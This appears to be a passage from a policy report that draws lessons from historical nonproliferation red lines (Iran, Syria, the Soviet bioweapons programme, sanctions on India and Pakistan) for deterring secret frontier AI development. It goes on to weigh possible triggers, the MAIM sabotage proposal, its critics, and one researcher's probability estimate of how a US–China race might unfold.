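Iran stayed below Netanyahu's line by turning some of its 20 per cent uranium into fuel for a research reactor, and at the end of 2013 its stock was still a little under 200 kg. Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, said in spring 2013 that Iran had crossed the line, and Netanyahu replied that it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn’t Crossed Israel’s Nuclear Red Line*. They probably disagreed about whether to count the converted uranium. Two well-informed Israelis could not agree on whether Iran had crossed the line,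 even though it could be expressed in kilograms and inspectors published the data.

Iran was also installing thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The line did not cover them, although they shortened the time Iran would need to make a bomb once it decided to. Altman and Miller (2017) examine this problem for several possible lines, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. Each has weak points that let a state make progress while limiting the punishment. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on drawing a line, because officials preferred things they could measure to the harder question of what Iran wanted.

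Netanyahu may not deserve the credit for the pause at 200 kg, because Iran was also under heavy oil sanctions and was talking secretly to the United States in Oman. In November 2013 Iran agreed to stop enriching to 20 per cent, and in 2015 it accepted a much lower limit, with inspections, in return for sanctions relief.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and the war of 2026

Donald Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller noted in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021. By mid-2022 it had about 43 kg at that level, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran was then well past Netanyahu's earlier red line,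 but for three years Israel responded with sabotage and threats and did not bomb the enrichment plants.

American officials were vaguer. *A Redline for Iran?* (Brewer and Miller) quotes President Biden's promise that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch" and his envoy's warning against advances that came "too close for comfort". *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), written for JINSA, a hawkish American think tank, urges the government to declare and enforce a proper red line. It cites a July 2024 American intelligence report that Iran had put itself in a better position to build a bomb if it chose to.

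By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, scientists and commanders. The Israeli commentator Gerald Steinberg (2025), in *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, presented the attack as an application of the 1981 doctrine. American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran then cut back its cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer say where the uranium was.

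American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a much larger war that was also about Iran's missiles and government. CNAS reported that diplomacy around the war was still affecting the oil price in September.

Analysts disagree about how far the 2025 strikes set Iran back and whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran had not decided to build one. The timing of the strikes does not closely match any published red line. Between 2022 and 2025 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and destroyed much of Iran's air defence, and Trump had returned to office. A rival that had studied only Israel's statements would have expected an attack much earlier.

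### Obama's red line in Syria

Syria had kept its chemical weapons secret for decades. It first acknowledged them in July 2012, when a foreign ministry spokesman said it would use them only against a foreign attack, but it didn't reveal how many it had or where they were. When a reporter asked President Obama about them on 20 August, he said that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculations. He didn't specify how many weapons he meant or how he would respond, but most people took his answer as a threat of force.

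Reports of small attacks began that winter. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had killed 100 to 150 people with chemical weapons and promised more help to the rebels. On 21 August rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government put the dead at 1,429, though other counts were lower.

Obama prepared missile strikes. After the British parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which it might well have refused. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

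Syrian forces went on to use chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, killing more than 80 people. Syria had either kept some sarin back or made more. Three days after the attack, Trump, who had set no red line of his own, ordered a strike on a Syrian airbase with 59 cruise missiles. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, international inspectors began working with the new authorities to find what remained of the programme.

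Obama's critics say he backed down and other adversaries noticed, though it is hard to show that any of them acted differently because of it. His defenders reply that his threat led to the removal of far more chemicals than a few days of bombing would have destroyed. Both may be right, since the disarmament deal depended on Syria and Russia believing he might still strike. The small attacks before August 2013 also look like the salami tactics described earlier. For a government worried about secret AI, the main difference is that Obama's line concerned the use of weapons, which was visible enough for people in Damascus to film on their phones.

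### Syria's reactor in 2007

With North Korean help, Syria built a reactor in its eastern desert near Deir ez-Zor and hid it from satellites inside a plain square building. Syria knew about the Begin doctrine, Israel's standing public threat to stop its enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons, but Israel had not warned it about this site.

In March 2007 Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside a building in Syria. According to The Jerusalem Post, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building contained a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, and Bush preferred to expose the site and press Syria to dismantle it. Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September and kept silent about the strike.

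Olmert's government hoped that staying silent about the attack would let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, avoid retaliating. Assad said that the jets had hit an unused military building, had the ruins bulldozed, and did nothing more. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Israel admitted the attack in March 2018.

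Israeli officials credit the silence with preventing a war. This is plausible, but Assad also had a much weaker army and did not want to draw attention to a reactor he should have declared to inspectors. Bush's plan might have worked as well, or it might have given Syria time to put hostages or air defences around the site. The silence also made the strike a weaker warning to others, because a government that does not admit to an attack cannot explain what provoked it.

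### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet case is probably the most useful of these for thinking about AI, because the state hiding the programme was a nuclear superpower. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop vaccines and medicines. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and neither Washington nor London had said what else it would do in response.

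In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States publicly accused Moscow the next year. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected American scientists found this explanation believable. Western governments got their breakthrough in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the whole organisation.

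President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher chose to protest in private. Their ambassadors delivered a joint complaint in Moscow in May 1990, and both leaders raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev that summer. They were negotiating with him over German unification and arms reductions, and a public scandal might have strengthened his opponents. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had removed much of the evidence and denied everything, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for producing vaccines.

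Boris Yeltsin officially ended the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and agreed to further visits. The visits stopped within a few years, before Western experts had entered the main military laboratories.

Historians still dispute how much Gorbachev knew and whether Russia closed everything down. They also disagree about the decision to keep the protests secret. Secrecy kept the arms talks going and got foreign experts into the buildings, but it gave Biopreparat months to prepare for their visits, and Moscow faced no visible penalty for deceiving the world for nearly twenty years. A government that found a secret AI programme in China or the United States could easily decide to protest in secret, as Bush and Thatcher did, for much the same reasons.

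A government may also keep a violation quiet because it fears that the news would push other countries into breaking the rules too. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an article on American handling of nuclear violations, makes this argument against the usual view that publicity improves compliance. If Washington revealed that China was close to automating AI research, for example, a third country might decide to start racing.

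### Sanctions fixed in law

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress passed a series of laws that required penalties for states seeking the bomb. These laws come closest to the automatic response in the opening table, but they also show how much an automatic law can depend on the people who apply it. From 1985, American aid to Pakistan required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush kept certifying this despite growing evidence to the contrary. For most of that time, they did so because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left.

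A 1994 US law required sanctions on any state that newly tested a nuclear weapon. The law was public, but India hid its test preparations. In 1995, American satellites spotted preparations, and the US ambassador used the satellite evidence to talk Indian officials out of a test. Indian engineers also learned from this what a satellite could see. In 1998 they worked largely at night, and American intelligence missed the preparations.

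India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. President Clinton imposed sanctions on India at once and offered Pakistan aid and aircraft if it did not test. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton imposed sanctions on it too. By July Congress had exempted food exports because American farmers wanted to sell wheat. Clinton eased many of the other penalties in November, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

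The threat of sanctions was specific, public and credible, but India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons within a month of each other. India's newly elected nationalist government wanted the status of a nuclear power and probably expected the sanctions to fade, as they did. Pakistan had just watched India, its main enemy, test. Scholars disagree about whether heavier or longer-lasting penalties would have stopped either country.

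### States that never started

When the threat of sanctions deters a government from seeking nuclear weapons, the sanctions are never imposed, so the case is easy to overlook. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for such cases. He analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He reasoned that the American laws that made the threat credible in the late 1970s would mainly affect states that depended on the United States, because they had a lot to lose. If so, dependence on the United States should reduce the chance of a state seeking nuclear weapons only after the threat became credible.

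Nicholas Miller of Brown University found that sanctions rarely stopped nuclear programmes that were already running, but that states that depended on the United States became less likely to start one. Nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, he says, and only a couple, Iran and Iraq, have done so since. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), Miller pointed out that earlier seekers of the bomb included American friends such as France, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan, while the later ones were Iran, North Korea, Iraq and Libya.

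*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, which extended the work. Sanctions on existing programmes succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. With so few cases, even a random sample would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 35 per cent. This sample isn't random, because it leaves out governments that the threat of sanctions deterred from starting. Suppose 40 governments want a bomb, and 30 of them depend heavily on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 27 of the 30 from starting. The other three doubt the threat, start, and give up when sanctions arrive. The ten independent states carry on despite sanctions. A historian who counted only the cases where sanctions were imposed would find three successes in 13, or 23 per cent, although the policy had stopped 30 of the 40 governments.

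The same reasoning explains why imposed sanctions sometimes work. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, notes that South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before Congress acted and did not expect to be penalised for them. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced wider international penalties than they had expected.

The reviewers mostly accept that the threat of sanctions mattered, but they question how much of the decline Miller can attribute to it. Fuhrmann notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so a statistical break in 1976 may partly reflect the treaty. Miller controlled for treaty membership and found a similar pattern, but the treaty may have changed expectations even among states that hadn't joined. Julia Macdonald adds that the main nuclear exporters also began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Jayita Sarkar lists the exceptions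 that Washington made for friendly countries, including waivers that allowed nuclear fuel to reach India after 1978, and doubts that a policy with so many exceptions had such a large effect.

Macdonald raises another problem that applies to most research on threats, which is that a government's defiance does not show whether it believed the threat. Taiwan's government continued its programme for some years despite American pressure. It may not have believed the threat, or it may have believed it but thought it could hide its progress or feared that the United States would abandon it anyway.

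Sanctions also depend on assuring states that they won't be punished if they comply. Writing for CNAS in 2019, Miller argued that Washington's assurances had lost much of their credibility. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after 1991, but the United States kept up sanctions and invaded in 2003. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO helped to overthrow him. Any leader asked to open a secret AI laboratory to American inspectors would know these examples.

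### Why the record is hard to read

These cases cannot settle whether a government should be clear or ambiguous, because there are very few of them and several involve the same countries. Historians also know only about the programmes that somebody found or that a government later admitted to. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. If it had not disclosed this, scholars might still disagree about whether it had built any.

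Successful deterrence leaves little evidence, because officials who decide against a weapon seldom record that a foreign threat changed their minds, and they may also have had other reasons. Miller could look for a pattern because he had data on many countries over fifty years and a policy that changed at a known time. Nothing comparable exists for the Begin doctrine or for red lines that one leader draws against one country.

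Circumstances also affect whether leaders choose clarity or ambiguity. Netanyahu drew his line in public partly because he had failed to persuade Obama to draw one. Bush and Thatcher kept quiet because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on other issues. If public threats failed more often than private protests, that might only be because leaders make public threats in harder cases. The same problem limits what can be learned from Taiwan and the 1991 warning to Iraq, which the section on ambiguity describes.

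It is difficult even to agree on the outcomes. The 1981 raid looks like a success if judged by whether Iraq had a bomb ten years later, but much less so if judged by whether Iraq was trying harder to get one. Judgements of Obama's red line similarly depend on whether its results are assessed as of 2014 or 2017.

### What carries over to AI

Some features of these cases seem relevant to AI. Biopreparat used the same skills and much of the same equipment as a vaccine maker, just as an AI laboratory can train military and commercial models in one building. Iran made progress on centrifuges while keeping its uranium below the limit, and a developer could likewise improve its algorithms while staying under a limit on computing power. Pasechnik revealed more than the satellites had, which suggests that governments should value AI researchers who want to talk at least as much as satellite images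 of data centres. The sanctions on India and Pakistan weakened as soon as American farmers objected, and sanctions that hurt chip companies could weaken too, because those companies have better lobbyists than the farmers did.

Miller's finding about dependence may also apply to AI. China has relied on foreign chips and chip-making machines, so the United States and its allies can threaten to cut off supplies. But American export controls already block many of the best chips, which leaves less to take away, and every new restriction gives China a stronger reason to make its own.

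The differences are larger. The table compares the historical cases with a secret attempt to train frontier AI.

| Case | Was the activity illegal? | Could the state strike back with nuclear weapons? | Time to decide after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Inspectors had found no breach | No | Years |
| Iranian enrichment, 2012–2025 | The IAEA found breaches, and the Security Council had ordered Iran to stop | No | Years |
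| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | Using them broke a long-standing ban | No | Weeks |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Yes, because Syria had not declared it | No | About six months |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Years |
| India's tests, 1998 | No, India had not joined the non-proliferation treaty | Not against the United States | None needed, because the law fixed the penalty |
| Secret frontier AI training | No treaty forbids it | Yes, if the state is China, Russia or the United States | Possibly weeks |

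The lack of a treaty affects how other countries would react. American and British officials could tell Moscow that it was breaking a promise, and the IAEA's board could declare Iran in breach the day before Israel attacked. But India's tests broke no treaty that India had signed, and its trading partners soon resumed normal business with it.

Private companies do much of the work in AI, whereas in the older cases they usually sold equipment to a state programme, as the French builders did in Iraq. A frontier AI company can run the programme itself, and its government may not know everything the company is training. That would make it much harder to decide whom to punish, though companies with foreign customers may be easier to hurt than an army.

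AI also moves faster than nuclear technology. Israel had months to argue about Syria's reactor and years to watch Iraq's, and Iran needed most of a year to approach Netanyahu's red line. A short training run would leave a cabinet little time to deliberate. Automatic sanctions don't require deliberation, but in 1998 they took effect only after the nuclear tests.

In most of these cases, a stronger state faced a weaker one. Israel could bomb Iraq and Syria without risking its survival, and the United States could cut off India and Pakistan with little harm to itself. When the hidden programme belonged to a nuclear superpower, the two governments that discovered it complained privately through their ambassadors and asked to visit.

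## Which AI activities and which responses could a government name?

No treaty forbids secret frontier AI training, so a government that wants to warn a rival about it must first say what it objects to. Armed forces routinely develop weapons and other technology in secret, usually without breaking any law. The US Air Force flew its F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. Countries that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, but they need not tell anyone the result.

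A government might object to the secrecy, scale, capability or military use of a rival's AI, and what the rival can do in response depends on which of these the government objects to. If Washington objects only to the secrecy, it should be satisfied once China declares the training site, even if engineers there keep training the same model. Declaring the site would not resolve an objection to scale. A warning about secrecy alone would also apply to the government's own classified laboratories, as the rival would point out.

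Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, distinguishes between deterring a state from developing military AI and deterring it from using it, and thinks deterring particular uses is more feasible. A government can hardly describe a future superintelligent system, or say which signs would show that a rival is close to building one. If everyone expects such a system to bring an enormous advantage, there may also be no threat large enough to stop a state from trying. She compares this to hacking, where great powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific circumstances.

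That is a good argument for naming uses if military AI develops much like other military technology. The argument is weaker if automated AI research could give a state a decisive strategic advantage before it used anything, which is the fear that motivates most proposals to deter development.

### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Could both sides define it? | Could outsiders see it? | Could a state approach it in small steps? |
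|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared computing power | Yes, but the number would go out of date | Large sites, often; small or rented ones, much less | Yes, by adding chips or dividing the work |
| Production of advanced chips | Fairly well, by type of chip or machine | Usually, because the factories are large and few | Yes, and China has already started |
| Automated AI research | Only in the extreme case | Hardly, without a source inside | Yes, one task at a time |
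| AI that threatens nuclear forces or their command | An attack, fairly well; the ability to attack, poorly | An attack, usually; the ability, hardly | The ability, yes |

Computing power is the easiest of these to express as a number, and it is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. But a limit on the number of chips at a site would not restrict how long they run. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days can do as much computing as 30,000 running for 30 days, so a state could stay under the limit and train the same model more slowly. A limit on total computing would close this loophole, but a satellite can't measure total computing.

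The two governments would also need to revise the computing limit over time. Suppose that each year engineers halve the computing needed for the same result. After three years, a state could stay within the original limit and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing when the governments agreed on the limit.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) favours earlier triggers, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.) A chip factory is hard to hide and takes years to build, so a worried government would have much more time to respond. MIRI accepts that earlier triggers would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

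The larger problem with using chip production as a trigger is that China is already openly trying to make its own advanced chips. Telling a state to stop something it is already doing is compellence, which is usually harder than deterring it from starting because the state has to give way in public. The trigger would also cover chips for ordinary business. China would probably see it as an attempt to keep the country poor, and many countries that buy Chinese goods might agree.

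### Where does automated research begin?

Hendrycks and colleagues define their main trigger as "fully autonomous AI research and development", which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. They imagine an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

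Almost anyone who could see that extreme case would recognise it. But AI systems already write code and help with experiments at the companies that build them, and MIRI expects the resulting speed-up to grow smoothly. It is unclear whether a company has automated its research if a member of staff still approves each experiment with a click.

To see why the word "fully" matters, suppose AI systems do their share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at the usual speed.

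| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

In this example, research reaches the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while people still do a tenth of the work, so a rival could truthfully say that its research was not fully automated. A government could set the threshold at 80 per cent automation instead, but it would then need to know how a foreign laboratory divides its work between people and AI, and the laboratory's own managers might disagree about the figure. Real research would speed up less than in this example, because experiments take time and computing power however clever the researcher is.

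Watching for a particular capability is also difficult. A company that sets out to build a better programming model will probably also make it better at AI research, whether or not it intends to. Foreign spies would have to predict how capable a rival's next model will be. MIRI points out that developers themselves often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they can improve a model considerably after training it.

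### AI and nuclear forces

A state would have a strong reason to respond to a threat to its nuclear forces, so a warning about such a threat would be easier to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI might locate hidden submarines or find all of a country's mobile missile launchers. A state with either ability could be tempted to think it could destroy a rival's weapons before the rival fired them.

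It isn't clear that AI will do this. Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks and thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every weapon. Dozens of warheads might survive. Lonergan also cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may be better at helping armies deceive each other than at showing them where everything is.

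A government could avoid this argument by naming an act instead of an ability. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018, for example, listed attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems and their warning systems among those that might bring a nuclear response. That wording covers an attack directed by AI without mentioning AI. The government would not have to prove what software the attacker had used, but its statement would not apply to a secret programme until an attack began.

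Even then, the act might be an accident. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, an unintended output from an AI system could look like a strategic signal when trust is low, and the speed of such systems leaves less time to check whether it was intended. Brookings divides a military crisis involving AI into initiation, action, effect and response. A government could tie its stated response to the effect, such as the loss of a warning satellite, and still leave itself time to find out who initiated it and whether they meant to.

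A government could also publish several levels of risk, each with a response, and revise them as the technology changes, instead of setting one fixed threshold. It might respond to unexplained construction with a question, and to evidence of a large undeclared training run with trade restrictions. This approach would suit a technology that advances gradually, and it would fit some Chinese statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). However, whoever revises the levels can change them for political reasons. If Washington raised the level during a trade dispute, Beijing would doubt that new satellite images were the reason.

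### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM sets out a range of responses to the automation of AI research. Hendrycks proposed it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate everyone else. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so they would have a reason to stop the project in either case. They would also have the means, because frontier AI depends on large data centres that are difficult to protect from spies, hackers or missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state which bids for dominance should expect others to disable its project, and that this is already more or less the situation between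 the great powers.

They arrange the possible responses on a ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage that slows or spoils the work. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the same targets, which they think would probably be unnecessary. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

They want the great powers to explain this ladder to each other, because "each side's readiness to maim must be common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Suppose American officials know that China is ready to sabotage an American project, but Chinese officials don't realise they know. China might then carry out an attack just to prove a readiness that American officials already knew about.

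The rest of the proposal is meant to limit the damage. Countries would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to bury or fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These inspectors could be AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand these inspections.

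There is some tension between common knowledge and covert sabotage. If engineers believe that a software fault ruined their training run, they have received no warning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it never learns who was responsible. That is true when the purpose is to make the project less likely to succeed, but if the government also wants to show its rival that it has crossed a line, the rival has to know that there was an attack and roughly what provoked it.

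### What the critics say

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND. The table shows MIRI's doubts about MAIM alongside Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to MAIM's critics.

| Condition | MIRI's doubt about MAIM | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Ordinary progress in AI also brings automated research closer | Inspections could make earlier lines enforceable |
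| Others can monitor the line | Automated research might lead to superintelligence too quickly | Most projections give it months or years |
| The deterring state can communicate the line clearly | No single small step obviously crosses it | States can clarify it through talks or early, limited sabotage |
| The deterring state is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage may only cause delay | Data centres, chip supplies and company security are all vulnerable |
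| It is willing to carry out the threat | Open attacks could damage relations and lead to escalation | Attitudes will change as officials understand the danger |
| The penalty outweighs what the rival would gain | Delay is a small price for a chance of world dominance | The threat can slow a rival and steer it away from the riskiest methods |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead it to take extreme risks | A state that expected a strong response would probably not continue at all costs |

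MIRI is less negative about the last condition than the table suggests, because leaders often dislike large risks and might not want to invest heavily in a project that others could ruin.

MIRI's most damaging criticism concerns inspections. To threaten sabotage over a secret project, a government has to know that the project exists. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat to obtain inspections, but without inspections the government may not know when to carry it out. MIRI sees only one way round this, which is to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival lets inspectors in. That would be blackmail, and a nuclear power would probably resist it. Inspections could support better red lines, but that doesn't explain how to get the first inspection. Ordinary negotiation might achieve that, but then the threat of sabotage would play a smaller part in obtaining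 inspections.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined developer. It notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. It also cites two tabletop exercises about superintelligence in which the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects without halting them. Such exercises mainly reflect what their designers and players expect, so they are weak evidence, as MIRI partly acknowledges.

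Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, raised another objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or others sabotage it, so it has no clear reason to give it up in advance. In the earlier calculation, the added penalty L would be zero. The rival might still save money by abstaining. Suppose the programme costs it 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. The rival then does better to abstain only if it thinks others have more than an 80 per cent chance of stopping the programme. If success would be worth 1,000, the figure is 98 per cent.

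Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent a bid for superintelligence. A rival that expects sabotage must pay for protection, which leaves less for research and shows others what it is planning. If protection raised the cost in the example from 20 to 50, a 50 per cent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter the rival, although good protection would also lower that chance.

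Mazarr restates the other objections from RAND in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. And if one side reached superintelligence before the other acted, it might be able to prevent the attack.

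Hendrycks and Khoja think such critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They argue that sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals would frighten governments even if no one had proposed MAIM. This is fair, but a government's announcements can still ease or worsen that fear, and it could announce a response other than sabotage.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small and uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could impose its will on the other. Under his proposal, the United States would keep up its own research, improve its intelligence work and make its society and data centres harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also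 relies on resilience instead of restricting progress.

Such a promise would be easier to keep than a threat to bomb data centres, but Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His proposal also depends on AI progressing gradually. If officials in Washington or Beijing came to expect a sudden leap, the promise would probably not last.

### Delaney's estimate

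Delaney tried to quantify the argument for MAIM, again for a case in which the United States is ahead and China is trying to hold it back. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* breaks the argument into similar steps, including the premise that China would rather risk war than accept American domination.

Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He thinks China's spies are good enough to follow American progress. However, many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and the Chinese government may find such futuristic ideas hard to accept.

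If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. China would have little reason to trust American promises about how the United States would use its advantage. But it might hold back because it feared American retaliation, or because it believed it could copy American models quickly enough to avoid falling far behind.

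He thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China acted. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might agree to slow its own work in return. But American hawks might refuse to give in, or companies might continue in places that were harder to attack.

Multiplied together, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 give about 25 per cent. The other outcomes follow from the same figures.

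| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China acts and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China acts and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

For every three cases in which Chinese attacks succeed, there are about two in which the United States refuses to back down, some of which might lead to a major war.

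The result is sensitive to the three judgements. The total would be 39 per cent if each were ten percentage points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower. The judgements are one researcher's opinions, based on arguments rather than a record of similar events. Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need to. Each figure is already conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them is correct if the figures are right.

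A warning that worked perfectly would hardly appear in this estimate, because the second step requires actual attacks. Delaney recognises that the United States might avoid a visible race if it expected China to attack and thought it would then have to give in. Either government's statements could also change the figures. For example, an American promise to retaliate severely would make Chinese attacks less likely, and a believable American promise not to use superintelligence against China would give China less reason to attack.

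The estimate of 25 per cent is for a race that China can observe. If an American project were secret, China would have to detect it first. If China had a 70 per cent chance of doing so in time, the estimate would fall to about 18 per cent.

### Comparing the responses

A government can name responses outside the MAIM ladder. The table ranks five responses roughly by how readily a nuclear-armed rival would believe the government would carry them out.

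| Response | Would the rival believe it? | Main cost to the government | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing the programme | Yes | It may lose an intelligence source | The rival may not care |
| A matching programme | Yes | Money, and pressure to neglect safety | The rival may expect one anyway |
| Sanctions and export controls | Often, if exporters and allies agree | Lost trade and possible retaliation | Smuggling, and fewer goods left to withhold |
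| Sabotage | Perhaps, if it is limited | Retaliation and loss of a secret method | It may only delay the project |
| Armed attack | Hardly | Possible war | It may miss much of the programme |

A government can easily expose a secret programme if it has evidence that it can safely publish. Lonergan notes that a government may need to deter private firms, and a firm's investors may react to exposure even if its own government doesn't.

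A government's threat to match a secret programme is easy to believe because the government might want to build the same thing anyway, but that also makes the threat weak. If a rival would gain 100 from a secret lead and 40 if the other government caught up, it would gain either way, so the threat would not deter it. The threat could work if the rival thought the resulting race would leave it worse off than before, perhaps because both sides might lose control of their systems. The rival would also have to believe that the government would hold back as long as the rival did. Washington would find that difficult to claim while American companies were building as fast as they could.

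Sanctions and export controls are probably the most useful responses to name in advance, because they can hurt the rival without destroying anything. But a government can only threaten to withhold what it still sells. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any AI treaty with China because they expect China to cheat. They want the United States to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much as possible now, including chips, software, cloud computing and skilled staff. This might slow a covert Chinese programme, but China would be denied these things whether or not it had one, so the policy would give it no reason to hold back or stop. Dodge and Hochberg don't claim that denial would reward good behaviour.

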